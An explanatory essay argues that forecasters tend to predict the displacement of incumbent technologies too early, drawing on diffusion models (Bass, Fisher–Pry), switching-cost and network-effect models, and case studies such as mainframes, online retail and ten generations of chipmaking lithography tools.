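# Overestimating the speed of competitive displacement in technology markets

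## What displacement means and what the argument claims

Competitive displacement happens when the leading firm or product in a market loses its lead to a rival. The leader is called the incumbent, and a newcomer is called an entrant. Much business forecasting tries to predict when an entrant with better technology will overtake an incumbent. In 1991, the technology writer Stewart Alsop predicted that the last mainframe, the kind of large central computer that handles bank withdrawals and airline bookings, would be unplugged on 15 March 1996. Alsop admitted the error in 2002, according to the Computer History Museum's *What Became of Mainframes?*, and IBM (2026) still reports mainframe revenue every quarter.

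In *'Mainframe Renaissance' Is Really the Revenge of the Non-Techies*, Alsop wrote that 1994 was "just the last gasp of a dying technology". IBM's mainframe sales had by then fallen by nearly half in five years, and Alsop was roughly right about the direction but wrong about the date. A common argument about technology forecasting generalises from such cases. On this view, incumbents do fall to better alternatives, some of them quickly, but people typically predict the fall too early, even when they are right about the direction.

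Rahul Kapoor and Ron Adner, management professors at Wharton and at Dartmouth's Tuck School, studied ten technologies that chipmakers introduced over forty years for lithography, the step that prints circuits onto silicon. Every new technology performed better than the one already in use, and industry roadmaps predicted that each would reach the mainstream in three to five years. More often than not it took twice as long, Kapoor told Knowledge at Wharton, and in many cases the technology never took off, even though the forecasters were specialists with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. This evidence covers only ten technologies in one industry, and Kapoor gave the overrun as a rough multiple in an interview. He also noted that inkjet printers overtook dot-matrix printers rapidly, whereas high-definition television took decades to become common.

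### Seven events that one forecast can hide

Some of the error comes in before anybody estimates a speed, through words like "replace" and "kill". A prediction that one technology will replace another may refer to any of these events:

1. A better product exists.
2. The better product is on sale.
3. Many people use it.
4. It outsells the old product.
5. The old product shrinks.
6. The old leader loses first place.
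7. The old leader closes.

Displacement, strictly, is the old leader's loss of first place. A new technology's time to dominance is the number of years from its first commercial sale until it outsells the old one. Alsop's prediction was more extreme than the old technology losing first place or being outsold, since it required every mainframe in the world to be shut down.

Shopping shows how far apart the events can lie. Online shops were on sale to the public, so to speak, well before 1999, yet in the last quarter of that year they took 0.6 per cent of American retail sales, according to FRED's *E-Commerce Retail Sales as a Percent of Total Sales* (2026), a data series from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. By the second quarter of 2026 the FRED figure had reached 17.1 per cent. Almost everybody now knows somebody who buys online, and online sellers are nowhere near outselling the rest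 of retail. (The total takes in cars and petrol as well as books, so the share is much higher in some trades.)

Sales outside the online channel have not shrunk either. Subtracting online sales from the totals of the U.S. Census Bureau (2026) leaves about $1,560 billion for the first quarter of 2025 and $1,602 billion for the first quarter of 2026, a rise of 2.7 per cent. These figures are not adjusted for inflation, and the quantity of goods sold may hardly have changed, but they offer little support for a forecast that shops would empty. Shop sales could grow even if online sales overtook them. If total retail sales doubled and the online share reached 52 per cent, shops would still sell more in dollars than they do today.

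The last events on the list can also happen without one another. A shoe chain can sell fewer shoes each year and remain the largest seller of shoes in shops, as IBM remained the leader in mainframes while its sales of them halved. The chain can then lose first place to an online rival and stay in business for decades, with higher sales than before if people buy more shoes. Whether it closes depends on its debts and rents as much as on its rivals.

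The events don't have to happen in the order listed. With digital music, many people used the product before anyone had a workable way to sell it. Digitopoly's *Amara's Law* recounts that the MP3 format had made it practical to send songs over a network, and the file-sharing service Napster had shown that people wanted them, while licences and means of payment were still missing. Apple's iTunes later sold songs legally, and subscription streaming took over only after that.

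Adoption means that people start to use the new product, whether or not they give up the old one. Substitution means that use of the new product replaces use of the old. Somebody who orders a book online that no local shop stocked has adopted online shopping without substituting it for a local purchase. A forecaster who counts that buyer as a customer lost to the shops is inferring the shops' decline from the wide use of online shopping, without evidence of substitution.

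Shrinkage has to be measured over a long enough period. IBM's mainframe revenue fell 20 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, but that was compared with the same quarter of 2025, when a new model pushed revenue up 61 per cent and gave IBM's mainframes their best third quarter in nearly two decades, according to CRN Asia's *IBM*. Revenue was therefore still almost 30 per cent higher than in the third quarter of 2024.

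### Base rates, reference classes and hazard rates

After choosing an event, a forecaster looks for its base rate, which is how often it has happened in comparable past cases. The cases the forecaster chooses as comparable are the reference class. Suppose a forecaster finds 40 past market leaders that faced a better rival, and 12 of them lost first place within ten years. The 40 leaders are the reference class, and the base rate is 12 in 40, or 30 per cent over ten years.

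Choosing the reference class is the hard part. People who start from inkjet printers and people who start from high-definition television will expect very different speeds from the next device, even if both calculate correctly. A class made up only of famous upsets is worse, because every incumbent in it was displaced, so the base rate is 100 per cent by construction.

People also neglect base rates that they know. Psychologists call one form of this the planning fallacy. Roger Buehler, who studies it, describes people who underestimate how long a task will take even though they know that similar tasks took much longer (Conversable Economist, *the planning fallacy or how i ever get anything done*, 2021). Forecasting a market differs from planning one's own work because the outcome depends on millions of other people, but the same remedy applies, which is to look up how long similar cases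 took before reasoning about why this one is special.

A base rate over ten years does not directly answer a question about three. For that one needs the hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened yet. Call it h. The chance that the incumbent keeps its lead through one year is 1 − h, and the chance that it does so for T years running is (1 − h) multiplied by itself T times. Whatever remains is the chance that the event happens at some point within T years:

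P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

In the invented class, P is 0.30 when T is 10, so h is about 3.5 per cent a year. The chance of displacement within three years is then 1 − 0.965³, or about 10 per cent, and within twenty years it is 51 per cent. A forecaster could therefore be right that the incumbent will probably be displaced eventually, but badly wrong to expect it within three years.

The formula assumes that h, the yearly chance of displacement, is the same every year, which is seldom quite true. An entrant that poses no threat with a thousand customers may pose one once it has a national sales force. If the entrant grows, a constant rate taken from a ten-year average will tend to overstate the danger in its first years and understate it later. When h changes from year to year, the chance of displacement over n years is 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − hₙ).

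### Where the expectation of speed comes from

Few people who predict the end of an incumbent use hazard rates. They are more likely to rely on one of a few general ideas about technology and competition, the oldest of which is creative destruction. *Capitalism, Socialism, and Democracy* (Schumpeter, 1950) argues that the competition that counts in capitalism comes from new goods, new methods and new forms of organisation, which threaten the foundations of existing firms, while ordinary price competition only reduces their margins. Schumpeter compared it to a bombardment, and the phrase "gale of creative destruction" has since suggested sudden change. But Schumpeter insisted on judging the process "as it unfolds through decades or centuries", and remarked that most new consumer goods first appear in a form too poor to conquer their markets.

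Harvard professor Clayton Christensen's term "disruptive innovation" is narrower than its popular use. It describes a product that starts out worse than the incumbent's on the accepted measures, but is cheaper, simpler or more convenient. It wins customers at the bottom of the market, or people who bought nothing before, and improves until the incumbent's own customers want it. The incumbent's managers ignore it at first because the early profits look small. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018) recall in *Disruptive Innovation* that in the disk-drive industry, where the theory began, incumbents tended to keep their position when an innovation was better on the measures customers already valued. Calling a rival disruptive because its product is plainly better, and predicting the incumbent's quick fall on that basis, therefore contradicts Christensen's finding.

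Christensen and colleagues complained that writers now apply the vocabulary of disruption to any new threat. They counted 66,773 articles in the general press that used it between 1993 and 2016, against 133 in academic management journals. The theory of disruptive innovation is also weak as a forecasting tool because it doesn't specify when displacement will happen. Clayton Christensen's *Disruptive Innovation*, a short summary on the author's website, lists personal computers as the disruptor of mainframes and minicomputers, and says only that the newcomer "eventually" displaces established competitors. How well the theory describes past cases is disputed too. In MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?*, King and Baatartogtokh found all four of the theory's main elements in only seven of 77 of its own showcase examples.

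Amara's law comes closest to the argument itself. Roy Amara, longtime head of the Institute for the Future, a Californian forecasting organisation, said that people overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Futility Closet's *Amara's Law* (2026) dates the remark to 1978 and compares it with a similar one about what people can do in one year and in five or ten, which the computer scientist J. C. R. Licklider called "a modern maxim" in 1965. Paul Saffo, who worked under Amara for more than a decade, told Ridley in *We overestimate the impact of innovation in the short term but…* that the first version is probably in a report from the 1960s or 1970s, and that Amara considered it a rule of thumb, not a law. Saffo apparently made the short-run error himself despite knowing the rule. In 1991, the year of Alsop's prediction, he wrote in the *New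 York Times* that the personal computers of the day were headed for "technological oblivion", a forecast included in Elon University's collection of old predictions.

Digitopoly attributes the first half of the law to friction. A tool that looks superior in the laboratory still has to get through purchasing departments, compatibility checks, training and users' existing habits. Engineers see little of this while they are designing, so they leave it out of their estimates. The explanation is plausible, and it makes the delay a regular feature of markets rather than a product of hype. It also bears on the second half of the law, because frictions do get solved, often by many firms at once, and the later effects then exceed what anybody had pictured.

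### What would count against the argument

The second half of Amara's law makes it hard to turn the first half into a general rule, because it describes forecasts that expect change to come too slowly. In 1998, for example, the economist Paul Krugman predicted that by about 2005 the internet would prove to have had no more effect on the economy than the fax machine. Ridley thinks people make this mistake when the first excitement fades and sceptics call a technology a disappointment, soon before it takes off. If forecasts that are too slow, like Krugman's, are as common as forecasts that are too fast, like Alsop's, then forecasters are inaccurate but not biased towards speed, and moving every forecast to a later date would make as many worse as better.

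Anecdotes cannot show which kind of error is more common. People more readily remember mistaken predictions that a technology would disappear than correct predictions that one, such as the mainframe, would survive. A fair test would collect forecasts recorded in advance, each with an event and a date, and count how many were too early and how many too late. The count must include predicted displacements that still haven't happened, since these include the largest overestimates of speed. It must also include displacements that nobody predicted, which count as underestimates even though there was no forecast. Kapoor acknowledged to Knowledge at Wharton that the evidence on forecasting in general was anecdotal, because nobody tracks the big technology forecasts after they come out.

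The argument would also be weaker if displacement had sped up. Base rates from the twentieth century would then be too low for the twenty-first, and people who expect the better product to win quickly might be right despite the older cases. *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (National Research Council, 2010) reports that home video users went from 90 percent VHS and 10 percent DVD to the reverse in under five years. But it also notes that the internet took almost three decades to get from its technical foundations to commercial use, so the apparent speed depends on which case one picks and when one starts counting. A record number of users in a new product's first year would not show a speedup either, since people can adopt a new product long before they stop using the old one. Better evidence would be a shorter time, across a whole reference class, between an entrant's first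 sale and the incumbent's loss of first place.

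## Models of why a better product can take years to win

An incumbent can keep its lead over a better product for years even if no buyer is foolish or lazy. Economists and marketing researchers have built several models in which this happens because news of the product spreads slowly, old machines still work, switching takes money or effort, users wait for one another to switch, or the incumbent responds. Some of the same models also produce sudden collapses, so they don't always support forecasts of slow displacement.

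### First purchases: the Bass model

The marketing scholar Frank Bass published the standard model of how a new product finds buyers in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). Bass assumed that the time at which people first buy depends on how many others already have. In its usual form,

new adopters per year = (p + qN/M)(M − N)

M is the number of people who will ever buy and N is the number who have bought so far, so M − N people have yet to buy. The first bracket is the hazard rate of a first purchase. Its p term, the coefficient of innovation, stays the same regardless of how many people have bought, while the term containing q, the coefficient of imitation, increases with N.

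Textbooks often quote p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 as typical. In a market of one million eventual buyers, sales then start at 3 per cent of the market, or 30,000 people, a year. Once 300,000 have bought, each remaining person's yearly chance of buying is 0.03 + 0.38 × 0.3, or 14.4 per cent, so the 700,000 who are left buy at a rate of about 101,000 a year. At 800,000 buyers the chance has risen to 33.4 per cent, but only 200,000 people are left, so the rate has fallen to about 67,000 a year.

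Sales therefore peak somewhere in between. Write F for N/M. Yearly sales as a fraction of M are (p + qF)(1 − F), which is largest when F = (q − p)/2q, here 46 per cent. To find the date, note that the ratio (p + qF)/(1 − F) starts at p and grows at the constant rate p + q, so after t years it equals p·e^((p+q)t). At the peak it equals q. Solving for t gives

T = ln(q/p)/(p + q) = 2.54/0.41 ≈ 6.2 years

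On these numbers, the product has reached 15 per cent of its eventual buyers after three years, 33 per cent after five and 81 per cent after ten. The timing of peak sales is sensitive to p, which is hard to know at launch. Halving p to 0.015 moves the peak to 8.2 years. *Extent and Impact of Incubation Time in New Product Diffusion* (Kohli, Lehmann and Pae, 1999) found that consumer durables with a longer gap between development and launch had a lower p and a later peak, so a product that spent years in development is unlikely to win quickly. Six years is also a fairly short time to peak. According to the research notes in *Product Adoption and Diffusion*, sales usually peak after 16 years in developed countries and 19 in developing ones, and take six to ten years to take off.

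Imitation is only one explanation of the curve. Geroski's *Models of Technology Diffusion* contrasts the epidemic model, in which people adopt late because they lack information, with the probit model, in which people adopt at different times because they differ in what they need or can afford. Both produce a slow start, a fast middle and a levelling off. Publicity speeds adoption a lot in the epidemic model, but it does very little for a hospital that already knows about a new scanner and cannot yet justify the price.

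Bass's equation covers first purchases only, so the curve describes adoption and leaves substitution out.

### Market share: the Fisher–Pry model

John Fisher and Robert Pry, two researchers at General Electric, proposed a model of substitution in 1971. Let f be the new product's share of the market. Its odds are f/(1 − f), the new product's sales divided by the old one's. Fisher and Pry supposed that the odds grow by the same factor every year, which means that their logarithm rises in a straight line:

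ln(f/(1 − f)) = k(t − t₀)

Here t₀ is the date at which the two products sell equally and k is the speed. (Setting p to zero in Bass's equation gives the same curve, with q in place of k.) The odds are 1/9 at a 10 per cent share and 9 at a 90 per cent share, so they must grow 81-fold in between. The natural logarithm of 81 is 4.39, so going from 10 to 90 per cent takes 4.39/k years.

Norway's switch to electric cars can be used to estimate k. According to Wagenvoort's Oxford doctoral thesis, *A brief exploration of S-curves* (2026), electric cars went from 22 per cent of new sales there in 2015 to 80 per cent in 2021. The odds rose from 0.28 to 4, about fourteen-fold in six years, so k is about 0.44 and the rise from 10 to 90 per cent takes about ten years. That is fast for cars, and Norway had strong policy support.

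The model also shows a common way of overestimating speed. Suppose an entrant's share rises from 5 to 10 per cent in two years. Someone who expects it to keep doubling every two years will forecast 80 per cent six years later. On the Fisher–Pry line, the odds multiply by 2.1 every two years, so the share after six years is 51 per cent, and 90 per cent is nearly twelve years away. Both forecasts fit the past exactly, and two years ahead they differ by only one percentage point.

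Fisher and Pry's model applies only to markets with two products. With three or more technologies, market shares no longer follow simple S-curves, so *Integrated assessment modelling as a positive science* (2017), a study of road transport and climate policy, treats the S-curve as a special case of more general competition equations. The model also describes how many people use a technology better than how much they use it. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that, when measured by intensity of use, technologies did not spread along the logistic curve that Fisher and Pry assumed.

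### Products already in use

For durable products, an entrant's share of the installed base lags far behind its share of sales. Suppose that a machine lasts ten years, that the machines in use are of evenly spread ages, and that the market is neither growing nor shrinking. Owners then replace one machine in ten each year. An entrant that takes half of all sales from its first day gains 5 per cent of the installed base a year, so it holds 15 per cent after three years and 50 per cent after ten, where it stays. Even if it took every sale from the first day, it would need five years to reach half.

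No entrant starts with half of sales. Let its share of sales rise by ten points a year instead, from 5 per cent in the first year to 95 per cent in the tenth:

| Year | Entrant's share of new sales | Entrant's share of machines in use at year's end |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 25% | 4.5% |
| 5 | 45% | 12.5% |
| 6 | 55% | 18% |
| 8 | 75% | 32% |
| 10 | 95% | 50% |

The entrant outsells the incumbent in year six, when it accounts for less than a fifth of the machines in use, and takes another four years to match the incumbent's number in use. A forecaster has to choose between the two dates. The first matters to a seller of new machines, but a seller of spare parts, repairs or software for the old ones can do good business until well after the second. Electric cars show the same gap worldwide. Wagenvoort puts them at about 20 per cent of new car sales in 2024 and about 5 per cent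 of cars on the road.

In this model, the speed of displacement depends mostly on how long the existing product or contract lasts. For software sold on three-year contracts, an entrant that wins half of all renewals holds half the base after three years. A free website has no machine to wear out and no contract to expire, so this source of delay is absent. Owners may also scrap a working machine early if the new one saves them enough money, which speeds up displacement.

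### Switching costs and network effects

Even when the old contract has run out, a user may stay. The theory of network effects owes much to papers that Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro wrote in the 1980s, and Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer later surveyed it together with the theory of switching costs. A stripped-down version fits in one line. Let a_I and a_E be what the incumbent's and the entrant's products are worth to a user on their own merits, after price. Let x be the share of other users who are already with the entrant, b the value of having all the others on one's own product, and s the switching cost. The user moves if

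a_E + bx − s > a_I + b(1 − x)

For example, if a_I = $100, a_E = $130, b = $100 and s = $20, the entrant's product is 30 per cent better. While everyone is still with the incumbent (x = 0), staying is worth 100 + 100 = $200 and moving alone is worth 130 − 20 = $110, so nobody moves, even though every user knows the entrant's product is better. If everyone moved together, each would get 130 + 100 − 20 = $210, which is $10 more than now. To attract even one user, the entrant's lead on merit, a_E − a_I, would have to exceed s + b = $120, which is four times its actual lead of $30.

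Rearranging the condition gives the share at which moving starts to pay:

x > 1/2 − (a_E − a_I − s)/2b = 0.45

When 44 per cent of users have left the incumbent, moving is worth $154 and staying is worth $156. When 46 per cent have left, moving is worth $156 and staying $154. Each further departure makes staying worse, and at 60 per cent the gain from moving is $30. The incumbent eventually loses all its users, even though neither product has changed.

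An entrant can stall before it reaches 45 per cent. If a fifth of users do not care what the others use, they move at once, because the entrant's $30 lead exceeds the $20 switching cost. The entrant then gains no more users, because at a 20 per cent share the others still find staying worth $50 more. If half of users did not care, the rest would follow them. An observer who had seen only the first 15 per cent leave could not tell which of these two markets it was. If instead all users care what the others use, each decides alone, and the entrant's lead grows by $10 a year, the incumbent loses no one for nine years and everyone in the tenth. Forecasts of imminent collapse would have been wrong nine times, and a forecast that the incumbent was safe, based on those nine years, would have been wrong in the tenth.

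Real markets are less stark than this model, partly because most people care about a few contacts, not all users. A company can move its whole staff in one weekend so that coworkers stay connected. A market may therefore switch group by group, and adoption may follow a smooth curve. An entrant can also make its product compatible with the old one. Users who switch then keep the $100 of network value, so switching is worth $210 to each user whatever the others do, and the barrier disappears. Complements such as apps can act like b, since few developers write for a product with few users. Experiments are needed to measure s for real people.

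An old product can slow the adoption of a new one even when the same firm sells both. Swaminathan and co-authors (2024) modelled how users and software developers adopted and abandoned successive versions of Microsoft's Windows, and concluded that the continued presence of earlier versions makes it difficult to move to a new one.

### Old and new side by side

In the models so far, each user chooses one product, but many people keep both, as older families do with a landline and a mobile phone. *Customer Segmentation, Leapfrogging, Switching, and Cannibalization* (Chandrasekaran, Tellis and James, 2018) therefore lets the rate at which people abandon the old product differ from the rate at which they adopt the new one. Earlier models of successive products required the two rates to be equal.

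Once the old product has finished spreading, their two equations are simple. Let m₁ be the share of households that the old product reaches and m₂ the extra share that only the new one will reach. Let F₂ be the fraction of eventual adopters who have taken up the new product so far, and F₁₂ the fraction of the old product's users who have given it up. Then

old product's users = m₁(1 − F₁₂)

new product's users = F₂(m₁ + m₂)

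If m₁ is 80 per cent of households, m₂ is 10 per cent and F₂ is one half, then 45 per cent of households have the new product. If people drop the old product as fast as they take up the new one, F₁₂ is also one half, and the old product falls to 40 per cent. If only a tenth of the old product's households have dropped it, it still has 72 per cent, even though the new product's sales figures are the same.

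*Ensuring Market Entry or Survival During Disruptive Technology Innovation* describes the published version of this work, which sorts the new product's adopters into four groups. Leapfroggers would never have bought the old product. Switchers had it and gave it up. Opportunists would have bought the old product but put off the decision, then bought the new one instead. Dual users have both. Only switchers and opportunists are losses for the incumbent. In the example with 72 per cent, the new product's 45 per cent consists of 5 points of leapfroggers, 8 of switchers and 32 of dual users.

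The 2018 paper fitted the model to seven pairs of old and new technologies in up to 105 countries, 441 combinations in all, with data from 1947 to 2016. The model fitted better than models with a single speed. Ten years after launch, the new technology had grown mainly at the old one's expense in only two of the seven pairs, dial-up to broadband and DVD to Blu-ray. In the other five, including telephone to mobile phone and personal computer to laptop, leapfroggers and dual users together contributed more. Leapfroggers were a larger group in poor countries and dual users in rich ones, so mobile phones could replace landlines in one place and be used alongside them in another. The three researchers conclude in the published summary that disruption is "neither always quick nor universal".

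This evidence has weaknesses. The researchers estimated the group sizes by fitting them to two national totals, without asking households what they had done with their old machines. This produces some odd results, such as the finding that most American tablet buyers were leapfroggers who had owned no personal computer. The sales data could equally reflect second and third devices in the same home. The study also covers only seven new technologies that became common enough for statisticians to track, which leaves out failures that would have displaced no incumbents. The researchers warn managers against underestimating switchers, who they found did most of the damage to film in American camera sales once digital cameras took off in 1999.

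### When the incumbent responds

The models so far leave out the incumbent's response. *Disruptive Timing*, an article in *Management Science*, models a game between two firms. The entrant chooses when to enter with a new technology, and the incumbent then chooses whether and when to switch to it. Each firm pays a fixed cost for its move. Both technologies improve over time on their own, and each firm also gets better at whichever technology it is using. An incumbent that switches loses what it has learned about the old technology.

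Customers choose between the two firms according to a standard formula, the logit:

entrant's share = 1/(1 + e^((u_I − u_E)/β))

Here u_E and u_I are the strengths of the entrant's and the incumbent's products, and β measures how much customers differ in taste. The log-odds of the entrant's share are (u_E − u_I)/β. Because the strengths grow linearly, the log-odds do too, which gives the Fisher–Pry curve again. The curve's speed, k, is the entrant's yearly gain in strength relative to the incumbent, divided by β. If β is 1 and the entrant starts 2 units behind and gains 0.5 a year on the incumbent, its share is 12 per cent at entry, 50 per cent after four years and 73 per cent after six.

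Now suppose that the incumbent adopts the new technology at the end of year six. The old technology's handicap disappears, and the two firms differ only by the entrant's six extra years of practice. If a year of practice is worth 0.1, the entrant's share falls to 65 per cent and stays there. The article distinguishes five kinds of disruption by the two firms' timing, along with a sixth outcome, Pretend Disruption, that only looks like one:

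| Outcome | Entrant | Incumbent | Entrant's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | enters at once | never switches | rises towards 100% |
| Postponed | waits | never switches | rises towards 100% |
| Passing | enters at once | switches later | rises, then constant |
| Phased | waits | switches later | rises, then constant |
| Partial | enters at once | switches at once | constant from the start |
| Pretend | enters at once | never switches | shrinks towards zero |

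Stockbroking is a partial example. Robinhood, founded in 2013, charged no commission on trades. Charles Schwab and other established brokers dropped their commissions too, and both kinds of firm were still in business in 2025.

In the model, a new technology that improves at a moderate rate is more dangerous to the incumbent than one that improves quickly. A fast-improving technology soon has an advantage obvious enough to justify the cost of switching. With moderate improvement, the new technology stays inferior for a long time while the incumbent keeps getting better at the old one, and by the time the new one is ahead, the incumbent would have to give up too much to switch. In the article's examples, disk drives and digital photography, the threat took as long as a decade or more to materialise.

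The most useful point for forecasting is that Perfect and Passing Disruption look identical while they are under way. In both, an entrant takes share year after year from an incumbent that does nothing, and only later does it become clear whether the incumbent was unable to respond or was waiting to. The model cannot supply dates for real markets because its customers choose again at every moment, without waiting for a machine to wear out or a contract to end. It also omits network effects, which the article lists as future work. The cases are illustrations, and the article acknowledges that outsiders cannot tell whether a late entrant was late on purpose.

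### How well the curves predict

A curve fitted to early data predicts dates poorly. The formulas above give a precise date for a given speed and final market size, but the first few years of data contain little information about either. *Product Market Forecasting using the Bass Model*, a textbook chapter, argues instead that the first few periods of sales can yield a fairly good forecast, and shows close fits for video recorders and answering machines. But both products succeeded, which nobody could have known from their first few periods.

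In a thesis, Wagenvoort measured the problem by simulating 10,000 S-curves with known true values and a little random noise, then fitting a curve to the part of each before a chosen stage. When the product had reached 5 per cent of its eventual level, the typical fitted curve put the ceiling at about 0.4 of its true height and the midpoint seven years ahead instead of ten. The errors did not go away until the product had reached 30 to 40 per cent. The estimated growth rate was about right because it shows in the steepness of the early curve. The ceiling is harder to estimate because a market that will saturate at 20 per cent looks almost the same as one that will saturate at 100 per cent when the product is at 2 per cent. A cruder but common fitting method did worse, with the middle half of its ceiling estimates ranging from 0.2 to 20 times the true value.

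These forecasts place the midpoint too early, but they also underestimate the market's final size, so overall they come out too low. Wagenvoort takes this as a statistical basis for Amara's law, though it supports only the law's second half, that people underestimate a technology's effect in the long run. Solar power is the usual example, because official forecasters kept expecting its growth to slow. The thesis offers a correction that removes the bias on average, but even then the middle half of the ceiling estimates made at the 5 per cent stage range from about 0.6 to 1.25 times the true value.

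Fisher and Pry's equation fixes the ceiling at 100 per cent, so nobody has to guess it, but this assumes that the old product disappears. Murray MacRae, a doctoral student at Massey University, reported two exceptions in *Forecasting the Decline of Superseded Technologies*. Radio cassette players in Morocco levelled off at 28 per cent, and video recorders in Denmark at 47 per cent.

MacRae (2018) ran the most direct test of whether such curves can predict an old product's decline. The thesis collected 25 series of products that had once held at least 70 per cent of their market and were losing it to a successor. MacRae fitted four curves, the logistic, Bass, Gompertz and log-logistic, to each series up to the last reading before its share fell below 50 per cent, and then compared the forecasts with what happened over the next one to four periods, usually years. The fits were nearly perfect,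 with an average R² of at least 0.98 on a scale where 1 is exact. The forecasts were not:

| Method | Average error, one period ahead | Average error, four periods ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 16.5% | 39.4% |
| Bass | 15.7% | 40.3% |
| Gompertz | 22.0% | 36.8% |
| Log-logistic | 16.5% | 51.0% |
| Straight line through the last three points | 12.3% | 50.6% |

The percentage errors somewhat overstate how far off the forecasts were, because they are fractions of a shrinking market share. In points of market share, the better methods were off by less than nine points on average, even four periods ahead. But the test was easy, because every product in it was already well into its decline, so the curves did not have to predict whether displacement would happen or when it would start. Even so, a straight line through the last three data points was more accurate than all four curves one period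 ahead.

The direction of the errors depended on the curve. The logistic curve forecast a decline that was too fast by two to five points of share, and the Gompertz curve one that was too fast by as much as 13. The log-logistic forecast was too slow by up to seven points, and Bass's curve was close to neutral. The choice of curve therefore partly determines the forecast, and past data give little help with that choice. In *Technological Forecasting*, Nigel Meade and Towhidul Islam counted 29 candidate curves and found it easier to identify a suitable class of curves than the best one, so they combined several forecasts.

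The best result for S-curve models comes from *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion* (Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues, 2026), which assembled 120 mature technologies, from canals to mobile phones, and found that one lopsided S-curve described nearly all of them. Forecasts made from the 5 per cent stage, decades ahead, were typically within a factor of two. An error of that size can still shift dates by years. If the forecast share is 50 per cent and the true figure is 25, then at a growth rate of 0.3 the entrant will reach 50 per cent almost four years late. The 120 technologies also all completed their S-curves, so the factor of two applies to products that are going to succeed, and a forecaster looking at a new product at 5 per cent does not yet know whether it will.

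## Histories of one technology replacing another

The models explain why a better product may take years to win, but a forecaster needs histories to learn how often it does and which cause of delay matters most. The most useful is Adner and Kapoor's study of ten chipmaking tools, because all ten served the same purpose for the same kind of customer, yet some won within two years and others failed altogether.

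### Better tools that customers could not fully use

Lithography works somewhat like printing a photograph. The chipmaker coats a thin disc of silicon, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive chemical called the resist. A lithography tool then shines light onto the wafer through a patterned plate, the mask. The light changes the resist wherever it lands, so the chipmaker can strip away part of the coating and etch the silicon underneath. Finer patterns make faster and cheaper chips, so chipmakers pay more for tools that can print them. *Innovation Ecosystems and the Pace of Substitution* (Adner and Kapoor, 2016) reports that a tool's resolution, the smallest feature it can print, accounts for 88 per cent of the variation in tool prices.

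Adner and Kapoor studied all ten generations of lithography tools that went on sale between 1972 and 2009. They used sales figures and specifications from the firm VLSI Research and interviewed 32 experts, most with more than 20 years in the industry. Customers knew about each new generation and were eager for its better resolution, so on the usual account of competition, each should have taken over the market quickly.

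The study explains the differences by separating a tool's performance as developed from its performance as used. Performance as developed depends on the tool's design and the components the toolmaker builds into it, mainly the light source and the lens. Performance as used also depends on complements that the customer has to combine with the tool, here the mask and the resist. Kapoor compared the situation to owning the best camera in the world when only poor film is on sale. He told Knowledge at Wharton that one new lithography tool was three or four times better than its predecessor, but an element that users needed was missing.

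The old tool's performance can also keep rising after its rival goes on sale, thanks to better lenses, masks or resists. Adner and Kapoor therefore ask how much new work the complements need before customers benefit from the new tool, and how much room is left to improve the old one. The answers give four combinations:

- If the existing complements will do and the old tool is near its limits, the new tool should win quickly.
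- If the existing complements will do but the old tool can still improve, the two should share the market for some years before the new one wins.
- If the new tool needs new complements and the old one is near its limits, little should happen until the complements arrive, and then the old tool should fall fast. Adner and Kapoor call this a "resilience illusion", because the old tool leads only for want of a usable rival.
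- If the new tool needs new complements and the old one can still improve, displacement should be slowest.

### Ten transitions in chipmaking

Most of the tools are named after the light they use. G-line and I-line are ultraviolet light with wavelengths of 436 and 365 nanometres. DUV stands for deep ultraviolet, and the number after it is the wavelength in nanometres. A dash marks a tool that never outsold the one it challenged.

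| New tool | Tool it challenged | New masks or resists needed | Room to improve the old tool | Years to dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | Contact | little | little | 2 |
| Projection | Proximity | little | little | 2 |
| G-line | Projection | little | little | 5 |
| DUV 193 immersion | DUV 193 | little | little | 4 |
| I-line | G-line | little | much | 7 |
| DUV 248 | I-line | much | much | 11 |
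| DUV 193 | DUV 248 | much | much | 11 |
| DUV 157 | DUV 193 | much | much | – |
| E-beam | Projection | much | little | – |
| X-ray | Projection | much | little | – |

The four technologies that won quickly fitted easily into factories. Proximity printing only moved the mask a tiny distance away from the wafer, which stopped the two from damaging each other. Immersion put liquid between the lens and the wafer but used the same light, masks and resists as the previous tool.

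I-line lithography tools could use existing masks and resists with small changes, but they took seven years to overtake G-line. (The count seems to include the launch year, since I-line went on sale in 1985 and overtook G-line in 1991.) This was because G-line's makers kept improving it for six years after I-line appeared, by fitting larger lenses. Nikon sold the first I-line tool, while Canon kept working on G-line and released I-line tools only when it could not improve G-line any further.

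DUV 248 went on sale in 1988, but the existing resists absorbed too little of its light to react properly. Chemists needed years to find a resist that was sensitive enough but did not also react next to the exposed areas. The number of conference papers on the problem peaked in 1994, and sales took off as the number fell. Meanwhile, a new masking technique improved I-line's resolution from 500 to 350 nanometres, so DUV 248 had to outperform a better version of I-line than the one available at its launch.

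E-beam lithography tools, which draw patterns on the wafer with electrons and need no mask, went on sale in 1976, and X-ray tools followed in 1978. Both lacked suitable resists, X-ray also lacked masks, and an e-beam tool could take ten hours to process one wafer. The G-line tool, also introduced in 1978, needed far less from its suppliers and displaced the projection tool before e-beam or X-ray was ready. Chipmakers also passed over DUV 157, because immersion let them print finer patterns with the light they already used.

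The ten transitions do not support Fabian Pease's conclusion that a new technology must be ten times better than an established one to displace it. Pease based this on a review of the many millions of dollars that chipmakers spent on e-beam and X-ray lithography. Kapoor noted that some new tools offered only a modest advance but met little resistance because customers could plug them in and use them.

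Four of the ten tools became dominant within five years, the longest time that industry roadmaps typically projected. The seven that succeeded took six years on average, but that figure understates how optimistic the roadmaps were because it excludes the three that never succeeded. A forecaster at launch could not have known which tools to exclude.

### What ten cases from one industry can support

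The customers in this study were large, expert companies with a strong interest in better resolution. Firms that needed the finest patterns made 60 to 75 per cent of the industry's capital spending from 1981 to 1998. Ignorance and habit can therefore explain little of the delay, and this market has no network effects. That makes the effect of complements easier to see, but the study leaves open how complements and network effects work together in markets such as messaging or payments. It also covers only one industry, so it can't show whether ordinary consumers would switch faster or slower than chipmakers.

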